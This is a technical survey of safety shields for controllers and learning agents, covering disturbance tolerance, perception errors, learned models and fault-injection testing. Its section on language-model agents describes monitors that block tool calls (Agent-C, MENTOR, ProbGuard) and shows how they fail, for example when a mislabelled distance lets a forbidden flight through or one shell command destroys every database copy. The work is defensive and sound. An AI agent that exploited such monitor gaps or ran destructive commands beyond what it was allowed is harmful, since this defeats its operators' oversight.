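The ball example also shows that safety can conflict with keeping the number of hits low. The controller has to keep the ball bouncing for 120 seconds with as few hits as possible. Without a shield, training produced a strategy that never hit the ball and failed in all 10,000 runs. Under the shield, the trained strategy used about 35 hits per run and never failed.

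None of these tools takes disturbance edges as a separate input, but a designer can get a tolerance guarantee from TempestPy by changing the model. This construction is also new. As in the unfolding of Grover and colleagues, each state records how many disturbances are still possible, starting from K − 1, and an adversary decides when they occur. For safety rules, with a risk threshold of 0, TempestPy then computes the same allowed moves as the counting shield. The changed model has about K times as many states as the original.

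For a reserve shield without a counter, the code that translates observations into model states can always report the largest number of disturbances, up to K − 1, that the robot can survive from its current position. It should not always report K − 1, because where the robot can't survive that many, every action has a risk of 1. TempestPy then falls back to the least risky actions and, since all are tied, allows every action, including the step into the pit from cell 1.

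## When the shield does not see the true state

The shields described so far look up the robot's current vertex in a table. On a real machine, that vertex comes from sensors. A neural network may misidentify it from a camera image, or the message that carries it may arrive late or not at all. If the shield then uses the wrong row, the table gives no protection, even if its entries are correct.

### One wrong reading

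Suppose the robot is on cell 2 of the corridor with a pit at cell 0, but the shield reads cell 4. The policy proposes a step towards the pit. The reserve shield with K = 3 allows a step from cell 4 to cell 3, so the robot moves from cell 2 to cell 1. The shield would have blocked this step if its reading had been correct.

The literature has not settled whether this mistake counts as a disturbance, so the analysis here is new. A gust on cell 2 would also have put the robot on cell 1, so 2→1 is already a disturbance edge. If the next reading is correct, the mistake has the same effect as one gust. The robot could have survived one gust from cell 2, but it cannot survive any from cell 1.

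In general, a wrong reading that leads to a wrong action counts as one disturbance if the true vertex has a disturbance edge to every possible result of that action and the next reading is correct. The designer can meet the first condition by adding disturbance edges, as for a missed intervention.

A wrong reading can also corrupt the shield's memory. If the rule limits the number of bumps into a wall and the sensors miss one, the stored count stays too low for the rest of the run, even if every later reading is correct.

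### A reading that stays wrong

Suppose that dirt on the lens adds two cells to every reading. The robot starts on cell 3, the policy always moves it toward the pit, and there are no gusts. The reserve shield with K = 3 reads 5, then 4, then 3, and stops the robot there, but the robot is actually on cell 1, where a single gust would push it into the pit. The winning-region shield allows one more step, which takes the robot into the pit.

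If every wrong approval counts as a disturbance, there are three disturbances, which is consistent with cell 3's resilience of 3. But the theory is useful only if disturbances are rare, and a dirty lens can cause one at every step.

Adding a disturbance edge into a second copy of the graph, as for a jammed wheel, does not work here either. The solver would compute a strategy that depends on which copy the system is in, with careful moves for the dirty lens. The real shield can't detect which copy it is in, so it can't achieve the tolerance that the solver would report.

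Neider and colleagues detect disturbances by comparing the actual vertex with the intended one, but this comparison does not reveal the dirty lens. The shield approves a move from "4" to "3" and then reads 3, so the two vertices appear to match. A sudden misreading is easier to catch. If the robot was staying on cell 2 and the next reading is 4, no move or gust can explain it. But the shield can reject that reading only if it remembers where the robot could have been.

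### Sets of possible states

*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) describes an exact method for a controller that can't see the true state. The controller keeps the set of all states that fit the history so far. After each action, it replaces the states in the set with all their possible successors, then removes those that don't match the new observation. These sets become the vertices of a larger game. The controller can guarantee a win using only observations exactly when it has a winning strategy in the larger game.

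This handles the dirty lens if the designer includes the lens's condition in the hidden state. A reading of 4 then means either cell 4 with a clean lens or cell 2 with a dirty one, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in both cases. A reading of 6 or 7 means the lens is dirty, because the corridor ends at cell 5.

The drawback is size, because a graph with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 states. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce the work by storing only the largest winning sets, since a strategy that wins from a set of possible states also wins from any subset of it. *Alpaga* (2009) implements this for parity games. The worst case remains exponential, but *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) shows that the game on sets has only polynomial size when the uncertainty is bounded. For example, if every observation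 leaves at most four possible states, there are at most 15 non-empty sets per observation.

The resilience algorithm for recurring goals has to run on the larger game, because the original game may not be determined. The construction also requires that the observations show whether the rule holds, so a robot that can't tell whether it has reached its charging station needs a more complicated construction. For safety rules, the designer can treat every set of states that contains an unsafe state as unsafe.

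The shield may not detect a gust. If it allows for one at every step, the set of possible states grows until it includes the pit, unless new readings shrink it. One solution, also new here, is to store with each possible state the largest number of gusts that may still come. Suppose the robot waits on cell 4 without readings and the designer wants it to survive one gust. However long it waits, the possibilities are cell 4 with one gust to come and cell 3 with none. To survive K − 1 gusts, the game needs up to (K+1)ⁿ − 1 sets. For the five open cells and K = 3, that is 1,023, compared with 31 without the counts.

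### Splitting the model into parts

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller receives observations instead of the state. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) build shields for POMDPs from sets of possible states, without using the probabilities. To limit the number of sets, they divide the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, where the computation for that part stops. At runtime, the controller may take only actions that all the relevant shields allow.

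| Test | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Time for the separate shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 by 6 grid | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 by 10 grid | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 by 20 grid | 401 | Over 100,000 s | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 by 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 16 by 16 grid | 49,235 | Over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues describe this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude in model size, but the listed sizes suggest a smaller one. The largest model that a single shield could handle had 10,368 states, and the largest listed for the separate shields had 49,235. Unshielded agents broke the rules 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield never broke them. The separate shields made learning harder, and 75% of training runs succeeded, compared with 90%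 for a single shield. After training, both reached 95%.

This method does not carry over directly to tolerance numbers. Suppose a designer splits the corridor into cells 1–2 and cells 3–5. The second part also includes cell 2 as a border state where the computation stops, but it contains no unsafe state, so an algorithm run on this part alone would give cells 3 to 5 resilience ω+1 instead of 3, 4 and 5. The algorithm would have to pass resilience values between the parts at their borders until the values stopped changing.

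### Using the probabilities of misreading

A shield that checks only what is possible treats a one-in-10,000 chance the same as an even chance. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested such a shield on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. The shield found no set of possible states from which safety was certain, so it blocked almost every run from the start.

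Their own method first uses labelled images to estimate how often the perception network reports each result in each true state. Because the data are limited, it uses a range for each probability. At runtime, it computes a range for the probability of each state and allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β throughout those ranges. In a small example, the probability of being in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 before an observation and between 0.538 and 0.871 after it. After the observation, an action that is safe only in state 1 is allowed if β is 0.5 but not if β is 0.6.

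The table shows results from 200 simulated runs of 20 steps for each shield, with β chosen to minimise failures. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action.

| Shield in the taxiing test | Failed | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| History, with one estimate per probability | 35.5% | 15.5% |
| History, with ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% |

A quarter of runs still failed with the best history-based shield. For β = 0.9, the formal guarantee is only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, although 74.5% of runs did not fail. In a test with a robot that has to refuel, computing the ranges took too long, but about 97% of runs finished safely with a shield that used only the current observation and a low threshold.

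The method can start from any shield designed for perfect perception, including the reserve shield. This suggests a way to count perception errors against the tolerance, though this is again new analysis. If β is 0.95, the reserve shield would have refused at most 5% of approved actions on average, had it seen the true state. Over 20 steps, perception errors alone could therefore use up one disturbance of the tolerance on average. These errors may occur in consecutive steps, and the estimate fails if dirt on the lens changes the error rates after the designer has measured them.

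*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler shield that needs no history. The perception network outputs a set of states for each image, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that are safe for every state in the set. The calibration assumes that images seen in operation resemble the calibration images, but a shield changes where the robot goes and so what its camera records. In a comparison by Scarbro and Mangal, this shield failed in 12.5% of runs at a high confidence level and got stuck in 85.5%. On the same perception data, the shield with ranges failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

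### Late readings

Suppose every reading is correct but arrives late, and the policy moves the robot from cell 5 towards the pit. The reserve shield with K = 3 should stop the robot on cell 3. If readings are one step late, it stops the robot on cell 2, and if they are two steps late, on cell 1. If they are three steps late, the robot falls into the pit even with no gust.

To handle delayed observations, the shield in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) stores the actions taken since the last state it received and uses them to work out every state the system could be in now. The safety game used to compute the shield can grow exponentially with the delay, so the algorithm increases the delay one step at a time and removes states that are already lost, since a longer delay can't make them winnable.

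For a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, synthesis took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. In another test, a robot collected treasure while avoiding a child who chased it. With a delay of three steps, its average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the number of interventions rose from 91 to 122.

When this shield has to replace an action, it can choose the one that leads to the highest "robustness", the length of the shortest path to an unsafe state. Robustness differs from resilience, as in the corridor with a shelter, where cell 6 has robustness 6 but resilience ω+1. The 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* includes the delay method and extends it to shields that restrict the policy's choices in advance.

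### Missing readings

*Safety Control Synthesis for Systems with Missing Measurements* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) considers readings that are exact when they arrive but are sometimes lost. It avoids the game over sets by describing the possible losses with an automaton, for example "at most two of any four consecutive readings are lost". Each time a reading arrives, the controller plans enough actions to cover the longest gap that could follow. If the next reading comes sooner, the controller discards the remaining actions and plans again. The result is an ordinary safety game whose vertices combine the system's state with the automaton's.

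In the example of a car and a pedestrian, missing readings do not shrink the winning region, because the car can always stop without them. But they restrict its other choices, so it crosses the intersection later than with full information. A car with no readings after the first would stay safe but never cross. Similarly, the robot in the corridor needs no readings to achieve its full resilience if it stays where it is.

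If gusts are added to this game, one disturbance edge may have to represent several of them. One move covers all the steps between two readings, so a gap of three steps can contain three gusts. Counting them as one would make the tolerance look too high, so the designer has to give such edges a weight of up to 3.

### Where memory returns

| Approach | What the shield looks up | What it must store between steps |
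|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets from single images | The set for the current image | Nothing |
| Sets of possible states | The current set | That set |
| Ranges of probabilities | The current ranges | Those ranges |
| Delayed readings | The last state received and the actions since | Those actions |
| Missing readings | The last reading and the automaton's state | The plan, the position in it and the automaton's state |

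For safety rules, the games over sets, delays and missing readings all have positional winning strategies on their enlarged graphs. But the shield has to compute its current vertex from past actions and observations, so it still needs memory, in the form of a state estimate.

A restart can erase that estimate. The shield must then start again with every state that fits the next reading, and there may be no action that is safe in all of them. A shield that relies on such an estimate therefore needs either storage that survives a restart or a way to stop the machine safely until the sensors narrow down its position.

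## When the graph is incomplete or learned from data

Even a shield that always knows its current vertex can fail if the graph is wrong. In *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding. Tolerance numbers depend on it even more than ordinary shields do, because they also depend on the disturbance edges, which describe events the designer may never have observed.

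### One missing edge

In the corridor with a pit at cell 0 and a shelter at cell 6, the shelter has resilience ω+1 because no gust reaches it. Suppose the shelter's floor could collapse and drop the robot into the pit, but the designer doesn't know this. The graph then lacks the disturbance edge 6→0.

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
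| Designer's graph | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ω+1 |
| True graph | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The shelter is as dangerous as cell 1, although it looks like the best cell. The no-loss shield makes this worse because once a robot enters the shelter, the shield keeps it there until the floor gives way. The robot could have survived any four disturbances on cell 5.

The missing edge can also be a normal result of an action. Suppose the floor can collapse whenever the robot stays on it, and the designer's graph omits this result too. Under the best strategy, the robot leaves the shelter at once, which gives cell 6 a true resilience of 5. The no-loss shield forbids leaving, so the robot can fall without any disturbance.

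Wrong labels have a similar effect. If the map omits a second pit on cell 3, a reserve against gusts doesn't help, because the robot can step into the pit without any gust.

The real state space may also be continuous or too large to list. A sound abstraction, such as the one in RESCOT, includes extra edges so that it misses none, but it needs reliable bounds on the system's motion and works only for systems with few state variables.

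### What an unlisted event costs

For safety rules, the proof behind the resilience values can be used to test whether a missing edge matters; this test is new analysis. A missing disturbance edge from v to v′ changes no resilience value if r(v′) ≥ r(v) − 1. Leaving out v′ as a normal result of an action that the shield allows at v does no harm if r(v′) ≥ r(v).

If an unlisted event does lower the resilience by more than this, it counts as one disturbance for each level lost. For example, an unexpectedly strong gust that pushes the robot from cell 5 to cell 2 counts as three disturbances, and the robot can still survive one ordinary gust. Under the no-loss shield, the robot stays safe as long as the total count for all events, listed or not, is less than the resilience of its starting cell. This rule doesn't help if the robot starts at ω+1, because a single unlisted event can lead anywhere.

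A designer can run the test on the robot's log. Whenever the robot arrives somewhere the graph does not list, a program compares the two values, adds the edge, and recomputes the table if necessary. This catches only events that the robot has already survived.

### What samples can show

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. The method tries every action in every state many times in a simulator and computes a range for each probability. These ranges define a robust MDP, a game in which an adversary picks the probabilities from the ranges.

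Their shield uses a violation budget, the probability with which a run may still break the rule. At each step, the policy may choose any random mix of actions that keeps the worst-case expected budget at or below its current level. Suppose the budget is 0.05, and the robot has a short route with a worst-case risk of 0.08 and a long one with a risk of 0.02. The policy may take the short route half the time, because the average risk is then 0.05. Unlike TempestPy's threshold for single actions, this limits the risk of the whole run.

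Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the shield stays within the budget if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Under further conditions, they bound how much the shield can reduce reward, and this bound shrinks as the ranges narrow.

Samples can prove that a transition exists but can't rule one out. If a transition never occurs in 20,000 tries, the 95% confidence interval for its probability still extends up to about 0.018%. That may be negligible for a rule with a risk limit, but resilience doesn't use probabilities, so a designer who relies on samples alone would have to include every disturbance edge that the samples don't rule out. Every controller vertex would then have a disturbance edge to an unsafe vertex, and no vertex could have a resilience above 1. A claim that a system survives even one disturbance therefore requires some knowledge besides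 the samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the point about missing transitions, but the consequence for resilience is new here.

The designer may know the graph, or may know only a minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists. In the second case, the designer can stop looking for further transitions once the lower confidence bounds on the probabilities of the observed transitions add up to more than 1 − p_min, because any other transition would have a probability below p_min. If an action has had the same result every time, this takes about 3.7/p_min samples at 95% confidence for that action, or 368 samples for a p_min of 1%. Ruling out a disturbance that occurs once in a million steps, the kind of rare event resilience theory was made for, takes about 3.7 million samples for each action in each state.

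The experiments used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever there was enough data to build them. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the probability ranges so wide that no shield existed. Shields based on a single best estimate of each probability often missed the required level with small and moderate samples. The safety measurements come from only 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, too few to detect a failure rate of one or two percent.

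### When the dataset is fixed

Sometimes the designer can't run further trials and has only a log of an earlier policy's behaviour. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from such a log. It gives each transition probability a range, and allows an action only if the system can still reach its goal safely with high enough probability in the worst case within those ranges. With probability at least 90%, all the ranges contain the true values.

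These ranges narrow slowly. In a graph with 1,000 transitions, 100 observations of an action leave a margin of about ±0.22 on each of its estimated probabilities. Reducing the margin to ±0.01 takes about 50,000 observations.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The largest was a Pacman maze with 118,000 states. Shielding helped most when the dataset was small. At every dataset size in the maze, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. In states where no action meets the safety threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover those states.

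The designer has to supply the transition graph and the list of unsafe states. Each transition in the graph keeps a positive probability even if it never appears in the log, so the shield accounts for rare events that the designer knows about. Transitions missing from the graph have probability 0 in the model.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also requires a known graph, but its method updates the probabilities while the agent trains. It compares robust shields, which assume the worst case, with optimistic ones. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show it to be acceptable. An optimistic shield allows the action, even though the true probability may exceed the limit. Designers face a similar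 choice with a disturbance edge that may or may not exist. Including it can make the shield stricter than necessary, but the reported tolerance can be wrong if they leave it out.

### Graphs computed by simulation

Simulation can produce the graph, but it can leave out transitions, whereas a sound abstraction errs by including extra ones. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs Uppaal Coshy builds can miss transitions, and note that more simulations make a complete graph more likely.

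The voltage converter experiment used three sample points per dimension and 20 simulations from each point, or 180 simulations per cell and action in two dimensions. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in each simulation, there is an 84% chance that none of the 180 produces it. The tool's statistical tests can reveal that the shield is unsafe because synthesis missed an outcome, but they use the same simulator, so they can't reveal a fault that the simulator doesn't model.

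A system can also leave the grid. In the bouncing ball example, the grid covers heights up to 11 and speeds up to 13, but a fast ball can exceed these limits. The tool sends every such transition to a dummy cell that the system can't leave. The designer can count this cell as safe or unsafe, let the tool decide by sampling, or have it stop with an error. For an ordinary shield, counting the cell as safe allows more actions. In a resilience computation, counting it as safe would give it the value ω+1, and a strategy chosen for high resilience would then steer the system out of the range that the designer has modelled. A resilience computation should therefore count the dummy cell as unsafe.

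Designers can also leave variables out of the grid to save time. The simulations then start with those variables at their initial values. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can make the shield unsound. For example, if the designer omits the wetness of the floor and the floor is initially dry, no simulation will include a slip on a wet patch.

The computed tolerance could be too high if a designer obtains disturbance edges from this tool by simulating once with normal disturbances and once with high ones, then taking the difference as RESCOT does. The normal simulations may miss a routine transition that the high-disturbance simulations find, and that transition would then count as a rare disturbance.

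### When no shield exists

The cautious response to these gaps is to add every edge that might exist. With enough extra edges, the environment player wins from the start and synthesis reports that no shield exists. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for a short sequence of events that shows the designer why synthesis failed, in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*.

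In their example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. The controller can satisfy each rule alone, but it can't satisfy both if the environment picks 1 and then 2, because the second y would have to be a whole number above 1 and below 2.

To find such a sequence, the method copies the variables for each of k steps and uses a solver to look for x values that break the rules whatever the y values are. The solver finds none for k = 1 and returns the values 1 and 2 for k = 2. This explanation is unconditional because the environment's moves don't depend on the controller's. When the environment has to react to the controller, the method looks for a conditional explanation instead. Either kind of explanation proves that no shield exists.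 The conditional search is complete up to k steps, but the unconditional search can miss violations that require the environment to react.

The same search could show why a resilience value is low, although Rodríguez and colleagues don't use it this way. The designer would let the environment cause at most k disturbances and search for a sequence that defeats every strategy. From cell 3 of the corridor, that sequence is three gusts in a row. From the shelter, once the designer has added the suspected edge, it is a single collapse, so the designer would know to inspect the floor before accepting a tolerance of zero.

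### Limiting the size of disturbances

A robot with many continuous state variables has too many cells to list. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, note that grid-based methods for computing safe regions work only below five state dimensions. They use a control barrier function, which assigns every state x a number B(x). It is positive in every state that the system must avoid. Wherever it is zero or negative, some control input must satisfy

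dB/dt ≤ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer B gets to 0, the more slowly it may rise, so it never becomes positive. A safety filter takes the input that the neural controller proposes and finds the closest one that meets this condition.

To make the filter robust, Knoedler and colleagues assume that the disturbance stays between two limits, d_min and d_max. They estimate the barrier function while the robot runs by simulating a fixed policy from the current state under several random disturbance sequences and recording the worst result. This requires no training, and on a real quadcopter with an inaccurate model, the robust filter performed better than a version that ignored disturbances. However, the random sequences may not include the worst possible one.

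*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for systems that move in steps. It illustrates the difference between limiting the size of disturbances and limiting their number. Suppose a robot is h metres from a pit and an error can move it by up to ε metres per step. The filter requires the robot's planned distance from the pit after the next step to be at least λh + ε, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the robot may stand still only if h is at least 10ε.

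For an error of up to 5 cm, the robot has to stay at least 50 cm from the pit. If it must also withstand gusts that push it 50 cm, the required distance grows to 5 m, even if such gusts come only once a month. In a corridor 3 m long, the robot would soon run out of room. If the designer keeps the 5 cm limit, the guarantee no longer holds after the first large gust. RESCOT avoids this dilemma by counting only the large gusts.

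### Barrier functions with a learned model

Ambadkar and colleagues call their method RAMPS. It learns a linear model from data, in which the next state is

z′ = Az + Bu + c + w.

Here z is the state or a list of features that a neural network computes from it, u is the control input, and A, B and c are learned. The remaining error w must not exceed ε in any component.

A shield sometimes has to check more than one step ahead. A pendulum's motor changes its speed at once but its angle only a step later, so checking only the next angle can't influence the motor's action. RAMPS therefore plans up to five steps ahead and allows for errors that can build up. It chooses the safe plan whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal, and executes only that action. If it finds no safe plan, it switches to a backup policy.

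The table shows the average number of safety violations during training for the best competing method and the best version of RAMPS on each task. Choosing the best version favours methods that have several.

| Task | Best competing method | RAMPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 87 | 25 |
| Hopper | 459 | 49 |
| Cheetah | 122 | 7 |
| Ant | 1,221 | 111 |
| Humanoid | 172 | 11 |

The humanoid has 348 state dimensions, far too many to cover with a grid. In the walking and running tasks, RAMPS needed the backup policy in fewer than 2% of steps. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed the allowance for model error, violations continued throughout training.

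The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. If a safe plan exists at every step, the system stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ bounds the chance that the model error exceeds ε in one step. In the experiments, setting ε at the 99th percentile of the observed errors worked best. With that setting, the paper's formula gives a δ above 0.01 however much data there is, so the guaranteed probability falls to zero within 100 steps. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent samples from one distribution, but a policy that keeps learning visits new states where the errors may be larger.

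For a neural controller that moves joints or rotors, it is usually better to start by limiting the size of disturbances, because small errors occur at every step and no practical graph exists. Counting disturbances suits separate events with large effects better, such as a missed intervention, a lost message or a jammed wheel.

The two can be combined, though this too is new analysis. Suppose each rare gust moves the robot at most 50 cm closer to the pit, and the designer wants the robot to survive two gusts. The filter can then treat the first metre beside the pit as unsafe, and give up 50 cm of this margin after each gust. This works only if a safe plan exists from every state in which a gust can leave the robot. For a machine with momentum, the designer also has to account for the speed each gust adds.

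### Agents based on language models

An agent based on a language model may type commands into a shell or click through web pages. Its possible actions include every string it can write, and the results depend on files, servers and other people. Such a system has no obvious finite graph. Recent work on formal enforcement builds one by keeping only the facts that appear in a rule.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which monitors an agent's tool calls, meaning its structured requests to outside programs. Before each call, Agent-C checks whether adding it to the sequence of calls would break a formal rule. For example, it can block access to data until the agent has called the authentication tool.

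Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) also ask in *MENTOR* whether the agent can still finish its task within the rules. In their example, a company manual requires employees to check the distance before booking a trip and forbids flights under 500 km. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic, and a program turns the formulas into a finite game. The agent chooses a tool call, and the environment determines its outcome. Each vertex of the game graph records only which requirements still apply, such as "distance not yet checked" or "booking still due".

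A strategy template then marks the calls that would break a rule and those that would make progress. If the agent tries to book a train too early, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance first. A separate solver checks the arguments, for example whether the agent has an acceptable reason for business class. If MENTOR has access to the model's token probabilities, it can also make forbidden calls less likely as the model writes them, as STARs do for the actions of a learned policy.

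The table shows the percentage of tasks in which all five runs succeeded, for two small commercial models and four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

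Each set has 43 to 57 tasks, which gives standard errors of 5 to 8 points, so Haiku's gain on the retail tasks may be due to chance. The improvement is clear overall, but many tasks still fail despite the formal game. Anand and colleagues point out that the translation from the manual may be wrong even if it agrees with every test case the language models generated. Another language model has to convert free text, such as a tool's report of a distance, into one of a few labels. MENTOR also doesn't check what the agent writes to people, and it lets the agent stop with duties unfulfilled once it reaches its call limit.

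MENTOR has no disturbance edges, but a wrong label is an obvious candidate for one. If the model that assigns labels marks 300 km as more than 500 km, that single error is enough for the shield to allow a forbidden flight. Requiring two distance checks to agree before any flight would stop a single error from having this effect, but it would help little if both checks returned the same confusing text, because the model might mislabel it twice.

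*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a system that learns its finite model from an agent's behaviour. It groups situations into symbolic states, estimates how often the agent moves from one to another, and intervenes when a violation becomes likely. In tests with simulated household agents and autonomous driving, it improved safety while preserving task performance. Its model is a Markov chain, which doesn't represent the agent's choices, so it can predict what the agent usually does but not what a better strategy could achieve. It therefore can't provide resilience values. A new version of the agent's language model could also change the probabilities.

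These finite models leave out any effect of a tool that no label records, which for a shell may be almost every effect that matters. Suppose a company keeps three copies of a database and wants to know how many destructive commands the shield would have to miss before every copy is lost. If each vertex records the number of intact copies and each missed command destroys one, three copies give a resilience of 3. But if a single command can reach all three, the graph lacks an edge from 3 to 0, and the true resilience is 1. The company can prevent that transition by storing the copies under separate accounts with no access to one another. For agents that use a shell, access controls that limit what one command can do may be the most practical way to make a small graph accurate.

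## Reading and testing the tolerance number

If the graph is complete and the shield preserves the robot's resilience, a value of 5 means that a run with fewer than five disturbances never breaks the rule, however long it lasts. The value does not give the probability of a fifth disturbance.

### The same number, very different lifetimes

In the corridor with a pit at cell 0, cell 5 has resilience 5, so the guarantee no longer holds once five gusts have occurred. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of a gust. A run of 1,000 steps then has ten gusts on average, and the probability of five or more is about 0.97. For the guarantee to hold throughout a run with 99% probability, the run can be only about 130 steps long.

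Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a very low probability at each step still happens eventually, so designers often fix a horizon, such as the mission time or the battery life. A tolerance number needs a horizon for the same reason.

The robot may still avoid the pit after more gusts than the guarantee covers. Suppose the controller moves the robot one cell away from the pit at every step without a gust, or keeps it on cell 5 if it is already there. The robot then falls only if gusts come faster than it can recover.

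Let hᵢ be the average number of steps until a robot on cell i first reaches cell i − 1. On cell 5 the robot simply waits for a gust, so h₅ = 1/0.01 = 100. On a lower cell, a gust takes the robot down at once with probability 0.01. Otherwise the robot climbs to cell i + 1 and has to come down two cells:

hᵢ = 1 + 0.99(hᵢ₊₁ + hᵢ), and therefore hᵢ = 100(1 + 0.99hᵢ₊₁).

| Descent | Average number of steps |
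|---|---|
| From cell 5 to cell 4 | 100 |
| From cell 4 to cell 3 | 10,000 |
| From cell 3 to cell 2 | 990,100 |
| From cell 2 to cell 1 | 98,020,000 |
| From cell 1 to the pit | 9,703,980,100 |
| Total | 9,803,000,300 |

The robot lasts about 9.8 billion steps on average, or 310 years at one step per second. A controller that leaves the robot wherever a gust has pushed it has the same resilience, but the robot then falls at the fifth gust, after 500 steps on average. Within 1,000 steps, the robot falls with probability 0.97 under this controller and about one in ten million under the first.

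### What a burst does to the estimate

The figure of 9.8 billion depends on the gusts being independent. In each row of the next table, gusts affect 1% of steps on average and the controller climbs back whenever it can.

| Pattern of gusts | Average number of steps before the robot falls |
|---|---|
| Independent | 9.8 billion |
| After a gust, the next step has a 50% chance of another | About 3,200 |
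| Always in bursts of five | About 500 |

Even rare bursts can matter. If nearly all gusts are independent but a burst of five comes once in a million steps, the robot lasts about a million steps. An error in the average rate is a smaller problem, since doubling the rate to 2% still leaves about 300 million steps.

A designer therefore has to test for independence, starting with a log of past runs. If gusts occur in 1% of steps and the log contains 1,000 of them, about ten should be followed immediately by another. If 500 are, the gusts are not independent. The designer should also compare gust rates across hours, places and weather, because a shared cause can produce clusters that a comparison of neighbouring steps misses.

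A log can't rule out rare bursts, though. After a million steps without a burst, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that bursts start less often than about three times per million steps. To support a lifetime of 9.8 billion steps, the designer would need about 29 billion steps without a burst, which would take more than 900 years at one step per second. The long lifetime follows from the assumption, and nobody could measure it directly.

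### Injecting disturbances

Waiting for natural gusts also won't test the shield well, because the robot almost never visits the dangerous cells. A tester has to put the robot in those cells and cause the disturbances. Grover and colleagues note that resilience analysis identifies the brittle points where a few disturbances can lead to failure, so the tester can use the table of resilience values to choose where to begin.

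The procedure below is new, although most of its parts come from published test methods:

1. Start at the vertices of lowest resilience that the shield lets the policy reach, then at those where disturbances can leave the robot.
2. At a vertex with resilience k, inject up to k − 1 disturbances, singly and in bursts, with different gaps between them. No run may break the rule.
3. In simulation or with a safety net, inject k disturbances with the worst timing, which the solver can supply.
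4. Repeat the tests with disturbances larger than those in the graph.
5. Run the same schedule of disturbances, with the same random seeds, on the policy without its shield.
6. Record interventions, violations and reward for every run.

For the corridor, suppose the shield keeps a reserve of K = 3 and the robot starts on cell 3.

| Injected disturbance | Expected result | What a different result would suggest |
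|---|---|---|
| One gust of one cell | The robot moves to cell 2 | A missing edge if the robot lands elsewhere |
| Two such gusts in a row | The robot moves to cell 1 | A missing edge or a failed shield if it falls |
| Three such gusts in a row | The robot falls | A broken injector or an overly cautious graph if it survives |
| One gust of two cells | The robot moves to cell 1 and an alarm sounds | A broken alarm if none sounds |

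The third test is easy to leave out because it is supposed to fail. Without it, a tester can't tell whether the shield tolerated the disturbances or the injector did nothing.

Each test needs a precise description so that others can repeat it. *EAST* (2026), a pipeline for testing robot policies in simulation, specifies the safety class, the injection method, the fault's settings and the random seeds. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) lists faults for sensors (wrong gain, offset, stuck value, delay, noise, lost packets, drift and spikes) and for actuators (stuck value, delay and lost packets). A spike may cause only one disturbance, but drift, a stuck value or a dirty lens can cause one at every step.

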